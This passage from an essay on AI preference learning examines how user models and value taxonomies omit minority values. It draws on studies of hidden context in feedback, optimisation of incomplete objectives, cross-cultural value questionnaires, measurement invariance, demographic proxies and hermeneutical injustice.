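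Collecting more choices doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from an unlimited number of such comparisons. They also show that the ranking generally comes out right if the hidden differences scatter people's opinions of every option in the same way. Values seldom have such a uniform effect. For example, a rater's sense of duty to her father changes her opinion of an answer that ignores him far more than her opinion of one that discusses him at length.

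The same researchers offer a way to detect hidden context. Their models estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, then calculate how much of the total variation the answer explains. They tried this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answer explained 0.89 of the variation on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined the halves without labels. A developer who sees a drop like this can tell that something unrecorded is affecting the choices, much as the Census Bureau could when many people chose "some other race", but can't tell from the drop what is missing.

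### Optimising an incomplete list

A wrong entry in a user model does more harm once the developer trains the assistant to score well on it. Under the usual method, the assistant's probability of giving an answer becomes proportional to

original probability × e^(score/λ)

where a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Take the woman's recorded weight of −0.6 on directness and two answers that the assistant was equally likely to give. One is direct and dutiful, with +1 on both features, and the other is roundabout and neglectful, with −1 on both. The model scores them at −0.6 and +0.6. With λ = 1 she gets the neglectful answer 77 percent of the time, and with λ = 0.25 she gets it 99 percent of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives this amplification for any score that is partly right and partly spurious. It includes an example in which training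 makes acceptable answers rarer, even though the score looked accurate on the training data.

Leaving out a dimension can do harm even when every recorded dimension is correct. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who wants more of several attributes in a world where limited resources eventually force trade-offs between them. A system optimises an objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. If the system settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the system can always trade a bit more of it for an attribute in the objective.

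Their main theorem is stronger. Choose any level of utility, however low. If the system keeps optimising, it will eventually push the person down to that level or below, under two conditions:

- The states that are both possible and at least as good as any given level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

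The first condition usually holds when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or is harder to achieve. The theorem applies to every incomplete list of attributes, whichever ones the designer includes.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers' measure includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the designers' measure improves throughout. Total utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

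Here the loss is modest, because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited loss requires values that can fall much further. A single answer to the woman can at worst leave out her brothers, so little can be lost there, but the loss could be greater if she follows such advice for years. Developers also normally stop training early and penalise the assistant for moving far from its original behaviour. The theorem gives good reason to expect that optimisation will eventually hurt unlisted values that compete with listed ones, but not to expect a particular amount of damage in a chatbot.

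Some harm occurs even when the missing value doesn't compete with the recorded ones. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that a system can be optimal for an incomplete reward and still fall short on the full one. If two drafts about the job abroad tie on every recorded dimension, the assistant has no reason to choose the one that takes the father into account.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. If the system leaves all unlisted attributes unchanged, any gain in the listed ones is a real gain, but the system needs a way to identify the attributes it should leave alone. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the list so that it contains whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. When the two remedies are combined, the process converges on the best possible state.

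### No variation in the menu

A choice reveals a value only if the options differ on that value. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues investigated how often they do. They surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose among four answers to each: two that expressed opposite values, one balanced answer, and the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta language model.

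Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One sets traditional values (religion, family ties, authority) against secular and rational ones. The other sets survival values (economic and physical security) against self-expression. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions can't cover human values. They used these two because any adequate method should at least recover differences this broad and well known.

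In every country, people's choices were spread widely across both dimensions. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. Its accuracy was 80 to 91 percent on examples the researchers had labelled. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

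Developers usually build a menu by having a model answer the same request several times, with some randomness. On average, only 15 percent of four-answer menus built this way contained a traditional answer, and 30 percent contained one that expressed survival values. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, so the problem extends beyond these 60 requests.

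The researchers then tested whether training could recover the values from such menus. They took requests from PRISM, a collection of choices by 1,500 people, and had GPT-4o pick the answer that best expressed a chosen value, which simulated a perfectly consistent rater. They adapted two Llama models to these choices, using one prompting method and three kinds of further training. Then they measured how often the adapted model expressed the value better than the original did, with 50 percent meaning that it had learned nothing.

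For traditional and survival values, further training on menus from a single model gave scores of 47 to 62 percent. Menus drawn from 21 models gave slightly higher scores, 53 to 65 percent. The researchers then asked one model to write four answers together, representing diverse values. Traditional answers appeared in 60 percent of these menus and survival answers in 53 percent, and the scores rose to 70 to 88 percent. The simulated rater and the training methods were the same in all three conditions, so the menus must account for the improvement.

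The 41 percent figure needs more caution than the training results. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which happened 61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 percent in India. The researchers excluded these cases because the default often gave people a second secular or self-expressive option, which skewed the range of options. With those choices included, preferences lean towards self-expression, although many people still favour survival values. Participants were also judging answers to requests they hadn't written. Inglehart and Welzel had used the two dimensions to explain differences between countries, but here the dimensions hardly separated the five countries, and the variation was among people within each one.

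Zhang and colleagues used the new kind of menu to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and for 44 percent of them people explained their choice in their own words. These explanations could reveal a concern that has no dimension, but the menus could still miss it because Llama generated the answers and determined what counted as diverse. A request for diverse values may produce a religious answer and a secular one, neither of which addresses what the woman and her brothers owe their father.

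### Whether more data or more dimensions would help

Developers could reply, correctly, that some of these five problems are specific to small models and that more data or a longer list of dimensions will solve them, though this depends on what kind of data they add.

More choices of the same kind don't fix any of these problems. They make the estimate of the woman's weight on directness, −0.6, more precise, and if 1,000 users become 10,000 in the same proportions, the best single factor still leaves out the same tenth. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows this in a simulation where the learner receives slightly wrong features. Additional comparisons reduce the random error, but the error from the features remains.

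Adding dimensions solves compression if the data contain enough choices by the people whose concern is at stake. It also helps with translation, but only if some comparisons separate the new dimension from the old one. If directness and kin duty correlate at −0.6, about 30 percent of pairs can show whether the woman is avoiding directness or seeking kin duty. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the equivalent calculation for two desirable qualities that nearly always occur together. If they correlate at 0.9, they point in opposite directions in only about 14 percent of pairs, so the estimated weights are unstable even though the model records both qualities.

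A longer list of attributes helps against optimisation but doesn't guarantee protection. If the designers of the recommender system add diversity of content to their two attributes, utility starts at 16 and ends at 17.3 instead of 14.1. But the theorem applies to a list of 300 dimensions as much as to a list of two if an unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

To correct for pooling, the developer needs to know who made which choice, or at least to ask a different question. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so anonymous pairwise choices can't distinguish them. If people instead pick the best of three, nobody in the first population picks B, but half of the second does. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove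 in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that pairwise choices can't reveal how people's tastes for different options are correlated, while best-of-three choices can. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that identifying types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. Even this information wouldn't show how strongly the low-income students feel about the grants.

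If all the answers on a menu treat the missing value alike, adding dimensions or raters won't help, so the developer has to change the answers. Varying them may not be enough. Community Alignment's menus were designed to be varied, yet the personal weights that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to its data did not improve predictions, even with 20 dimensions or for users with at least 250 comparisons each. For 60 new users, weights fitted to five comparisons predicted choices about 1.2 percentage points less accurately than the users' shared taste did. These tests used only 200 English-speaking users and built the dimensions from one existing preference model. If that model doesn't represent the relevant values, adding more dimensions and comparisons won't find them.

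## Whether value questionnaires and demographic groups capture minority values

A developer who suspects that a model's dimensions leave something out can use existing ones. Psychologists and political scientists have written questionnaires about values and personality for decades, and a company usually knows or can guess a user's age, sex and country. Researchers have tested both the questionnaires and the demographic groups on many thousands of people, so there is good evidence about where each fails.

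### A questionnaire by Chinese scholars

In 1980 the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede published four dimensions on which national cultures differ, based on surveys of IBM employees. Two of them, individualism and power distance (how readily people accept unequal power), are among the 31 values in VISPA. Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, suspected that Western researchers would find only what they thought to ask about. He organised a network called the Chinese Culture Connection, which asked Chinese scholars to name the values that mattered most in their culture and turned the answers into a 40-item questionnaire.

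University students in 22 countries filled in the Chinese Value Survey. The researchers averaged the answers for each country and applied factor analysis, which looks for items whose scores rise and fall together. In 1987 they reported four dimensions. Three correlated strongly with three of Hofstede's dimensions. The fourth, Confucian work dynamism, set thrift and persistence against values such as protecting one's face, and matched none of his. Hofstede later added a version of it as a fifth dimension.

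The Chinese questionnaire had no match for Hofstede's "uncertainty avoidance", or discomfort with ambiguity, so each questionnaire lacked a dimension that the other measured. Still, two groups who started from different cultures agreed on three dimensions out of four, so those three are unlikely to merely reflect who wrote the questions.

Confucian work dynamism became famous because it correlated at 0.70 with countries' economic growth from 1965 onwards. But with only 22 countries, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 0.9, and the researchers were looking for outcomes that would correlate with their dimensions.

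The woman with the sick father would have found her concern on this questionnaire under filial piety, but that item didn't get its own dimension. In the country averages, it fell at the same end of a dimension as patriotism and the chastity of women, opposite tolerance and harmony with others. A system that used the four dimensions would place her nearer to patriots than to tolerant people, though she may well be tolerant and care little for her country.

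### The Big Five in the Bolivian Amazon

Most personality questionnaires measure the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Psychologists derived these from English words for describing people, assuming that a language has a word for every difference that matters. They then found the same five in more than 50 societies and often called them universal, but most of the people they tested were literate city dwellers, and many were students.

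Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, tried a standard 44-item personality questionnaire on the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. They interviewed 632 adults from 28 villages, who averaged 1.2 years of schooling. A Tsimane research assistant read the questions aloud and recorded answers on a five-point scale with drawings. Translation took several rounds. Tsimane has no word for "art", so the team translated "few artistic interests" as not liking to play music, sing, tell stories or draw. They dropped "has an active imagination" because they found no phrase that people understood consistently.

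They then checked whether the questions meant to measure one trait went together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k questions whose answers correlate with each other at r on average, it is roughly

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Researchers usually want at least 0.70, which for eight questions requires an average correlation of about 0.23. The team also compared the pattern of answers with that of 2,793 American students, using a measure on which 0.90 counts as a good match.

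| Trait | Alpha among the Tsimane | Match with American students |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Openness | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Neuroticism was the least reliable scale, with an alpha of 0.31 on eight questions. That means an average correlation of about 0.05 between questions, so knowing that a Tsimane man says he gets nervous easily barely helps you predict whether he is often tense or moody. The average match with the American pattern was 0.62.

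The team tested whether the Big Five fitted poorly because people who had rarely seen a questionnaire didn't know how to answer one. Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish fitted the Big Five no better than the rest. Correcting for a habit of agreeing with everything didn't help, and the habit was about as strong as among Germans with little education. When a separate group of 430 people rated their husbands or wives, the match fell to 0.56. The only change that helped much was removing the 16 items that count against a trait, such as "is shy" for extraversion, which raised the match to 0.76. Response habits therefore probably account for part of the failure, but 0.76 is still a poor match.

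Gurven and colleagues found two clearer dimensions in the answers, which they describe as prosociality and industriousness. When 34 people answered again about a year later, their prosociality scores correlated at 0.74 with their earlier ones, higher than for any of the Big Five. The correlation for industriousness was only 0.36, and 34 people is a small sample. Both dimensions came from translated American questions, so they can't include anything those questions leave out. Gurven and colleagues mention that researchers who began with Chinese descriptions of personality found a "tradition" factor independent of the Big Five.

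On the American questionnaire, agreeing with "is reserved" lowers a person's extraversion score. Among the Tsimane, people who agreed with it also tended to agree with "is talkative", probably because they took "reserved" to mean not boastful. A sociable, modest man would say yes to both, and a user model based on the American scoring would rate him as less outgoing than he is.

The Tsimane are an extreme case. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites research in which a short Big Five questionnaire worked acceptably in large samples from 19 countries on every inhabited continent, but was more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement. Schwartz's theory of values, which supplied ten of the dimensions in PrefPalette, also fits less well in poorer societies. Borrowed scales therefore tend to work best for people like those on whom psychologists developed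 them.

### Splitting fairness in two

Questionnaires can also miss differences in values among the people who wrote them. Moral foundations theory, proposed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph in 2004, explained moral judgments through five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Hundreds of studies used its questionnaire. Critics objected that "fairness" covered two ideas that people often set against each other: giving everybody the same and giving more to those who contribute more.

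Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, rewrote the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to separate equality from proportionality. They first tested 116 statements on people in the United States and India, then cut the list to 50 after further rounds in Iran, Ecuador and China, among other places. They gave those 50 to 3,902 people in 19 more countries, in samples that roughly matched each country by age and sex, and kept the 36 that worked best.

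Scores on equality and proportionality would correlate strongly if the two were one concern, but the average correlation across the 19 countries was 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. If one Belgian scored 5 out of 5 on equality and 1 on proportionality, and another scored the reverse, both would score 3 on a fairness scale that weighted the two equally. An assistant using that score would discuss pay rises with both in the same way. The researchers chose the split before collecting the data and dropped statements that blurred it, so the study doesn't prove that fairness has exactly two parts. But dropping those statements can't easily explain correlations so close to zero.

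*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* had earlier reported that the original five concerns held up in 30 societies, although individual questions carried different weight in different places. This doesn't contradict the later split, because such a test can show that five dimensions fit the answers acceptably but can't rule out a sixth concern, particularly if the questionnaire barely covers it.

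The revised questionnaire still has no dimension for duties to kin. The one statement about parents, "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue", counts towards authority, along with statements about strong leaders and traditional values. If the woman gives it 5 and the other five authority statements 2 each, her authority score is (5 + 5 × 2) / 6 = 2.5. Someone lukewarm about all six could get the same score. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has a rival theory, morality as cooperation, in which family is one of seven separate concerns. Serious research supports both theories, and a developer's choice between them would determine whether the woman's main value appears in her user model.

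Atari and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in their samples was educated enough to complete a survey online, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024). This limit matters less for a company whose users are all online than for a theory of human morality.

### Whether a scale means the same everywhere

Even a questionnaire that covers the right values may measure them differently in different countries. Survey researchers test for this by assuming that a person's answer to a question depends on the value behind it:

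answer = τ + λ × value + error

Here λ is how strongly the question reflects the value, and τ is the average answer expected from people with a value of zero. A scale has measurement invariance if these numbers are the same in every country. If only λ is the same, researchers can compare how the value relates to other things in each country, but not its average level. Suppose people in two countries care equally about self-expression, at 3 on some scale, and λ is 1 in both. If τ is 1 in the first country and 0 in the second, the average answers are 4 and 3. This could easily happen with a question about signing petitions, which is riskier in some countries than in others.

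José Alemán and Dwayne Woods ran tests of this kind on scales from the World Values Survey, including the survival and self-expression dimension that Zhang and colleagues later used to compare people with language models. They concluded that the scales don't measure the same thing in all the countries where researchers use them. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls that he and a colleague tried the same test and found so many differences between countries that their statistical models never reached a solution.

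Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, whose scales these were, rejected the test itself. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they argue that a scale is valid if it relates to other things as theory predicts, whether or not people's answers to its questions correlate with each other. Their example is "emancipative values", an index of support for personal freedom and equal opportunity. They say such an index can be strongly linked to other features of a country even if individuals' answers show no coherence.

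Suppose that 20 percent of people in country A accept homosexuality and 20 percent think children should learn independence, while in country B both figures are 80 percent. Suppose also that people's answers to the two questions are uncorrelated within each country. The national averages would still be perfectly correlated, so an index that combines them could predict a great deal about countries, but it wouldn't describe an outlook that links the two answers in individual citizens.

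Rudnev objects that researchers who reason this way never have to accept data as evidence against their concept. If answers to the questions don't correlate in Uganda, they can conclude that Ugandans haven't yet developed the value. He also appeals to construct validity, which good predictions don't establish. In a response that Rudnev (2016) posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel answered that demanding internal coherence leads scholars to discard measures with important real-world links. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) disputes the statistics behind Welzel's position, and *Against the Mainstream* (2023) restates that position. Zhirkov and Welzel (2024) return to the dispute in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, using attitudes to sexual freedom.

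Welzel and Inglehart may be right about national averages, since a political scientist explaining why some countries become democracies doesn't need each citizen's answers to cohere. But a user model has to describe one person. Rudnev points out that a score of 0.5 on such an index can mean full tolerance of homosexuality and no interest in children's independence, the reverse, or a moderate amount of each. An assistant advising a parent would need to know which. The critics' standard is therefore the right one for user models, and a scale's success in comparing countries is little evidence that it will suit individuals.

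Some psychologists doubt that even coherent scales capture minority values. *If Gordon Allport was right, the Likert-type personality scales must be very poor descriptors of personality* defends the view of Allport, an early personality psychologist, that traits found by factor analysis describe an abstract average person. That view may go too far, but factor analysis, like other ways of compressing data, does tend to miss concerns that few people share.

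### Demographic groups as stand-ins for values

Instead of using a questionnaire, developers can use what they know about a user's age, sex, religion or politics. They may reasonably expect this to help, since such groups differ on average. PsyPost notes that religious people in the moral foundations study scored higher on loyalty, authority, purity and equality. These differences don't establish how much a group average reveals about one member, which Sorensen and colleagues devised a way to measure alongside their value profiles.

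Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a profile of each rater from some of the rater's past judgments. The researchers then trained a second, smaller model to predict the same rater's other judgments from the profile. They also trained versions of that model that received the rater's demographic details, the past judgments themselves, or no information about the rater instead of the profile. They used half the raters for training and the other half for testing.

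To score each version, they used the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater actually chose. Lower is better. The usable information in a description is the improvement it brings:

information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

Suppose the model gives a rater's actual answers a probability of 0.50 with no information about her, 0.64 with her past judgments and 0.60 with only her profile. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.693, 0.446 and 0.511. The past judgments reduce the loss by 0.247 and the profile reduces it by 0.182, so the profile keeps 0.182 / 0.247, or 74 percent, of the information in the past judgments.

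The figure of more than 70 percent on four large datasets is a share of what the past judgments reveal, not of what the person values. One of the four datasets, ValuePrism, contains no individual raters. It links moral judgments to particular values, rights and duties, and the researchers treated each of those as a rater. The result there shows that a language model can infer a value from judgments that express it, which is easier than describing a person who holds several values at once.

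Demographic details did much worse. Three of the large datasets included them: those on American political opinions, hate speech and offensive chatbot conversations. Even with up to 18 details per person, they improved predictions significantly only for the political opinions, where party and ideology were strong predictors. That exception was almost inevitable, since people join parties partly because of their opinions. On the other two datasets, the text profiles contained more usable information than all the demographic details combined.

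The team also sorted raters into a few groups, each with a single shared profile. For political opinions, the groups were largely liberals and conservatives, although the model wasn't given anyone's politics. For the chatbot conversations, two groups kept 60 percent of the usable information, and when the researchers used four groups, nationalities and other demographic categories were spread almost evenly across them. The main difference among these raters was how easily they took offence, which is not a demographic category, so developers who recruited raters by country, sex and age would have had no reason to look for it.

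Although the evidence is against treating group membership as a substitute for a person's values, demographic data are still useful. Sorensen and colleagues stress that such data help check whether a system serves some groups worse than others. They also found that combining profiles with demographic details usually gave the best predictions.

### Language models that imitate a group

A developer can also tell a language model to answer as a member of a group would, such as a woman of 45 or a blind person. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested this in a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found two faults.

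The models misportrayed some groups, giving answers closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members said themselves. Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. People seldom state their identity when they write online, so much of the text that mentions a group comes from outsiders. The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. Changes to the instructions and settings reduced both faults but didn't remove them.

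Flattening is especially bad for people whose values are in the minority within their group. Suppose that a fifth of the women in some country judge family advice by duties to kin. If the model gives every woman from that country the most typical answer, it leaves out those duties even for the fifth who care about them. If it reproduces a stereotype of devoted daughters, it applies the duties to every woman and is wrong about four-fifths of them. No single answer can be right for both groups, and even a model that reproduced the real variety of values would still need evidence of which values a particular woman holds.

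### Whether people would recognise themselves

Text profiles avoid this problem because they start from one person's choices, but they may still misdescribe that person's values. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can explain the same judgments, and that the language model may produce one of them arbitrarily. The woman's choices would support "prefers thorough, considerate answers" about as well as "puts duties to relatives first". Either description could predict her next choice, but she would recognise herself only in the second.

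Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the wording of profiles mattered. They showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions for the same question and asked it to match them. It was right 80 to 96 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. So if a profile mentions individual liberty, the predictions change in the way a reader would expect. This helps anyone who wants to edit a profile, but the test only compares a profile with the predictions made from it, so a false profile could pass as easily as a true one. To find out whether profiles are accurate, researchers would have to show them to the people described. Sorensen and colleagues list this as future work, along with a study of whom the profiles represent badly.

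That second study is needed because the overall figure could exceed 70 percent even if profiles kept no usable information for some raters. For example, if everyone's past judgments are equally informative, and profiles keep 80 percent of the usable information for 95 percent of raters and none for the other 5 percent, the overall figure is 0.95 × 80 = 76 percent.

### Users with unusual preferences

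Dong and colleagues examined individual users when they compared eight ways of personalising a preference model. One of their datasets used eight existing scoring models as simulated users. Seven mostly matched the majority preference, but the eighth matched it only 33 percent of the time, making it the only clear minority user in the study.

An ordinary preference model, trained on everybody's pooled choices, failed to capture the minority user's preferences. Training a separate model for each user worked well. Another method, which shares information between users and adds a learned description of each one, had the best average accuracy, up to 6 percent better than separate models, but it served the minority user only partly. A developer who chose by average accuracy would have picked a method that was worse than separate models for the person who most needed personalisation.

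Separate models have a drawback besides the amount of data they need. In two of the three datasets, training a model on one user's preferences made it worse at judging safety and reasoning, by up to 20 percent. Another method, which learns from many users how to adapt quickly, came close to the accuracy of separate models after 30 to 300 choices from a new user. That makes it more practical, though the published comparison for new users gives averages and doesn't report results for minority users separately.

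One simulated user is very little evidence about people. This one was also unusually easy to notice, because it disagreed with the majority two times out of three. The only real people in the study were five workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and they agreed with the majority 81 to 87 percent of the time. The woman with the sick father could have an agreement rate in the same range. If 5 percent of her choices concern family, and she always opposes the majority on those but agrees with it on 90 percent of the rest, she agrees with it 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 percent of the time overall.

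Eldagla and colleagues' discouraging finding was that personal weights made almost no difference to accuracy on Community Alignment, but the same arithmetic limits what this shows. Suppose that personal weights raised accuracy from 60 to 70 percent on family questions for people like her, and that those questions made up 0.9 percent of all comparisons. Overall accuracy would rise by only 0.009 × 10 = 0.09 percentage points, too little to stand out. Their data contain no evidence that this happened. To find out, researchers would have to report accuracy separately for those people and questions.

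## Whether it is wrong for designers alone to choose

Whoever picks the dimensions decides which values a system can respond to, and most of the people affected have no part in that decision. The case that this wrongs them has four premises:

1. Any usable taxonomy omits some values or merges them with others.
2. Predictive accuracy does not settle which values to omit or merge.
3. People whose values a taxonomy omits or merges bear a cost.
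4. Designers owe people who bear such a cost a say in the choice, or at least a justification for it.

The conclusion is that designers should not choose alone. All four premises sound modest, but each faces a serious objection.

### From "which values" to "whose"

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) examines how developers turn a vague goal such as "alignment with human values" into training data. A developer first picks the dimensions that raters will judge, then decides whether to define them or let raters interpret them. Google chose safety as one dimension for its LaMDA chatbot and defined it using its own AI principles. Anthropic chose helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness for an early assistant, but mostly let raters decide what the words meant. Anthropic's raters therefore had some influence over the definitions, but both companies chose the dimensions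 themselves.

Kirk and colleagues say that the question of which values an AI system should follow becomes a question of whose values, because somebody decides what properties a well-aligned system has and somebody interprets those properties.

Personalisation lets each user supply her own values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, present it as a possible escape from the "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which feedback from typically fewer than 100 people shapes a system that hundreds of millions use. But if users only get personal weights on a shared list of dimensions, they still depend on whoever wrote the list.

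### Whether free text removes the list

A critic of the first premise can say that modern systems don't need a list of dimensions, because a developer can ask raters which answer is better without naming any. Kirk and colleagues (2023) agree that such open questions can reveal concerns nobody anticipated. But the answers don't include people's reasons, and raters may fall back on shortcuts such as length. Free text can preserve reasons, and a large language model could reread a user's whole history before every reply.

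A model usually uses only some of the words it could, though, and its habitual vocabulary can limit it as a fixed list of dimensions would. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a test in which language models played invented people. One model rejected a neurotic, disagreeable accountant as incoherent, although such accountants exist. A model with habits like this could also "correct" a real user with an unusual combination of values.

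Developers turn free text into lists of categories because lists are easier to search and compare. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system at a bank in which a language model writes short descriptions of customers from their transactions. The system clusters similar descriptions and names each cluster. Searches use these names instead of the original descriptions, so an unusual description can affect a search only through the name of its cluster. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) used a language model to code people's views about AI and instructed it to use only the value tags provided. This makes answers comparable but leaves out any concern that has no tag.

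Any profile short enough to be useful leaves something out, and a system that keeps a user's whole history must still select what matters for the question at hand. The premise therefore holds even if some free-text systems have no hidden list, which these examples don't rule out. With free text, the omissions vary from user to user, so they are harder to notice.

### Whether accuracy can make the choice

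If every taxonomy leaves something out, developers could use data to choose what to omit. They would set aside some users' choices, try several taxonomies, and keep the one that best predicts those choices. This looks fair because it doesn't depend on any designer's opinion of family or religion. It also removes dimensions that don't help predict anyone's choices.

Suppose a developer has room for one more dimension and must choose between humour and duties to kin. Adding humour improves predictions by 2 percentage points for the 60 percent of test users who care about it. Adding duties to kin improves them by 20 points for 5 percent of users. Averaged over all test users, the gain is 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 points for humour and 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 point for duties to kin, so a developer who goes by the average would choose humour.

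Now suppose the developer recruits test users from places where 10 percent care about duties to kin, and 60 percent still care about humour. The kin-duty dimension then gains 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 points and wins. It also wins with the original users if the developer treats a mistake about family advice as twice as bad as a mistake about a joke. All three calculations are correct, but they differ because the developer has to decide whom to test and how much each mistake matters before it can measure accuracy.

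The natural default of testing on current users favours the people a product already suits, because current users are those who haven't given up on it. Counting every mistake equally, which is also a natural default, is a judgment about importance, and a strange one if it treats a bad joke as being as serious as bad advice about a dying father. Even when developers agree on the test, two sets of dimensions can predict every choice equally well. For example, "directness" and "conciseness" can be replaced with their sum and difference without making the predictions any better or worse.

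### Hermeneutical injustice

The third premise is that omission harms people. One harm is worse answers, but philosophers have described others that a person could suffer even if the answers were good.

Miranda Fricker introduced the idea of hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice in a 2007 book. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives her definition: "having some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because of prejudice built into a society's shared concepts. *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) explains the background condition, hermeneutical marginalisation, in which a group has less than a fair chance to contribute to the concepts everyone shares. The injustice happens when a member of the group needs to understand or explain an experience and can't, because the shared concepts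 don't cover it.

Her best-known case is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University because a professor was sexually harassing her. The term "sexual harassment" didn't exist yet. *Hermeneutical Injustice Distortion and Conceptual Aptness* recounts that Wood gave "personal reasons" for leaving when she applied for unemployment insurance, and that her claim was denied. The claim form recorded harassment as a private matter, much as a user model can record a user's duty as a preference for long answers. Wood later met other women with similar experiences, and together they came up with the term "sexual harassment".

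Fricker compares a gap in shared concepts to a free health service that excludes dentistry. The exclusion applies to everybody, but it harms only those who can't afford a dentist. Similarly, a user model with no dimension for duties to kin harms only the minority of users to whom those duties matter.

The woman with the sick father differs from Wood because she understands her own reasons, and so do her brothers. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) discusses marginalised groups that have their own concepts for their experiences, and Fricker agrees that these groups can suffer hermeneutical injustice when outsiders don't share those concepts. Her mildest example is Joe, an educated, middle-class white man in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. A religious fanatic is stalking him, and he could explain this to almost anyone except the police, because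 their form has no box for it.

Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, objects that Fricker can't properly account for Joe, because her definition requires the victim to belong to a marginalised group. This matters for user models because many people with a minority value profile are in Joe's position. The woman may meet Fricker's condition if she belongs to a community from which developers never recruit raters. But if she just has an unusual view of family, Fricker's definition doesn't count what happens to her as an injustice, even though the same thing happens in both cases.

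Designers don't need to intend any of this. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, stresses that hermeneutical injustice is never simply deliberate, although people can still be to blame for it. Careful listening reduces it, but it keeps returning as long as some groups have much less social power than others. A developer who knows about the gap and chooses to ignore it commits a related wrong, which *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists as wilful hermeneutical ignorance.

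Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice fits user models imperfectly, because it is about what people can explain to each other. If an assistant's profile of a woman leaves out her duties to kin, she still has the concept and can talk about those duties with her brothers. The account applies more directly when another person relies on the profile, such as a social worker who reads it before meeting her.

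### Fragmentation by profiling

In Fricker's cases, prejudice affects which concepts a society forms. Milano and Prunkl argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that profiling can do similar damage by showing everyone something different, so that people can't compare their experiences. They call this epistemic fragmentation. It can stop people from forming a concept, or stop those in charge from adopting one that a community already has. It can also stop someone from seeing that a familiar concept applies to her. For example, a woman who sees only adverts for low-paid jobs may know what sex discrimination is, but she can't tell whether men are seeing the same adverts.

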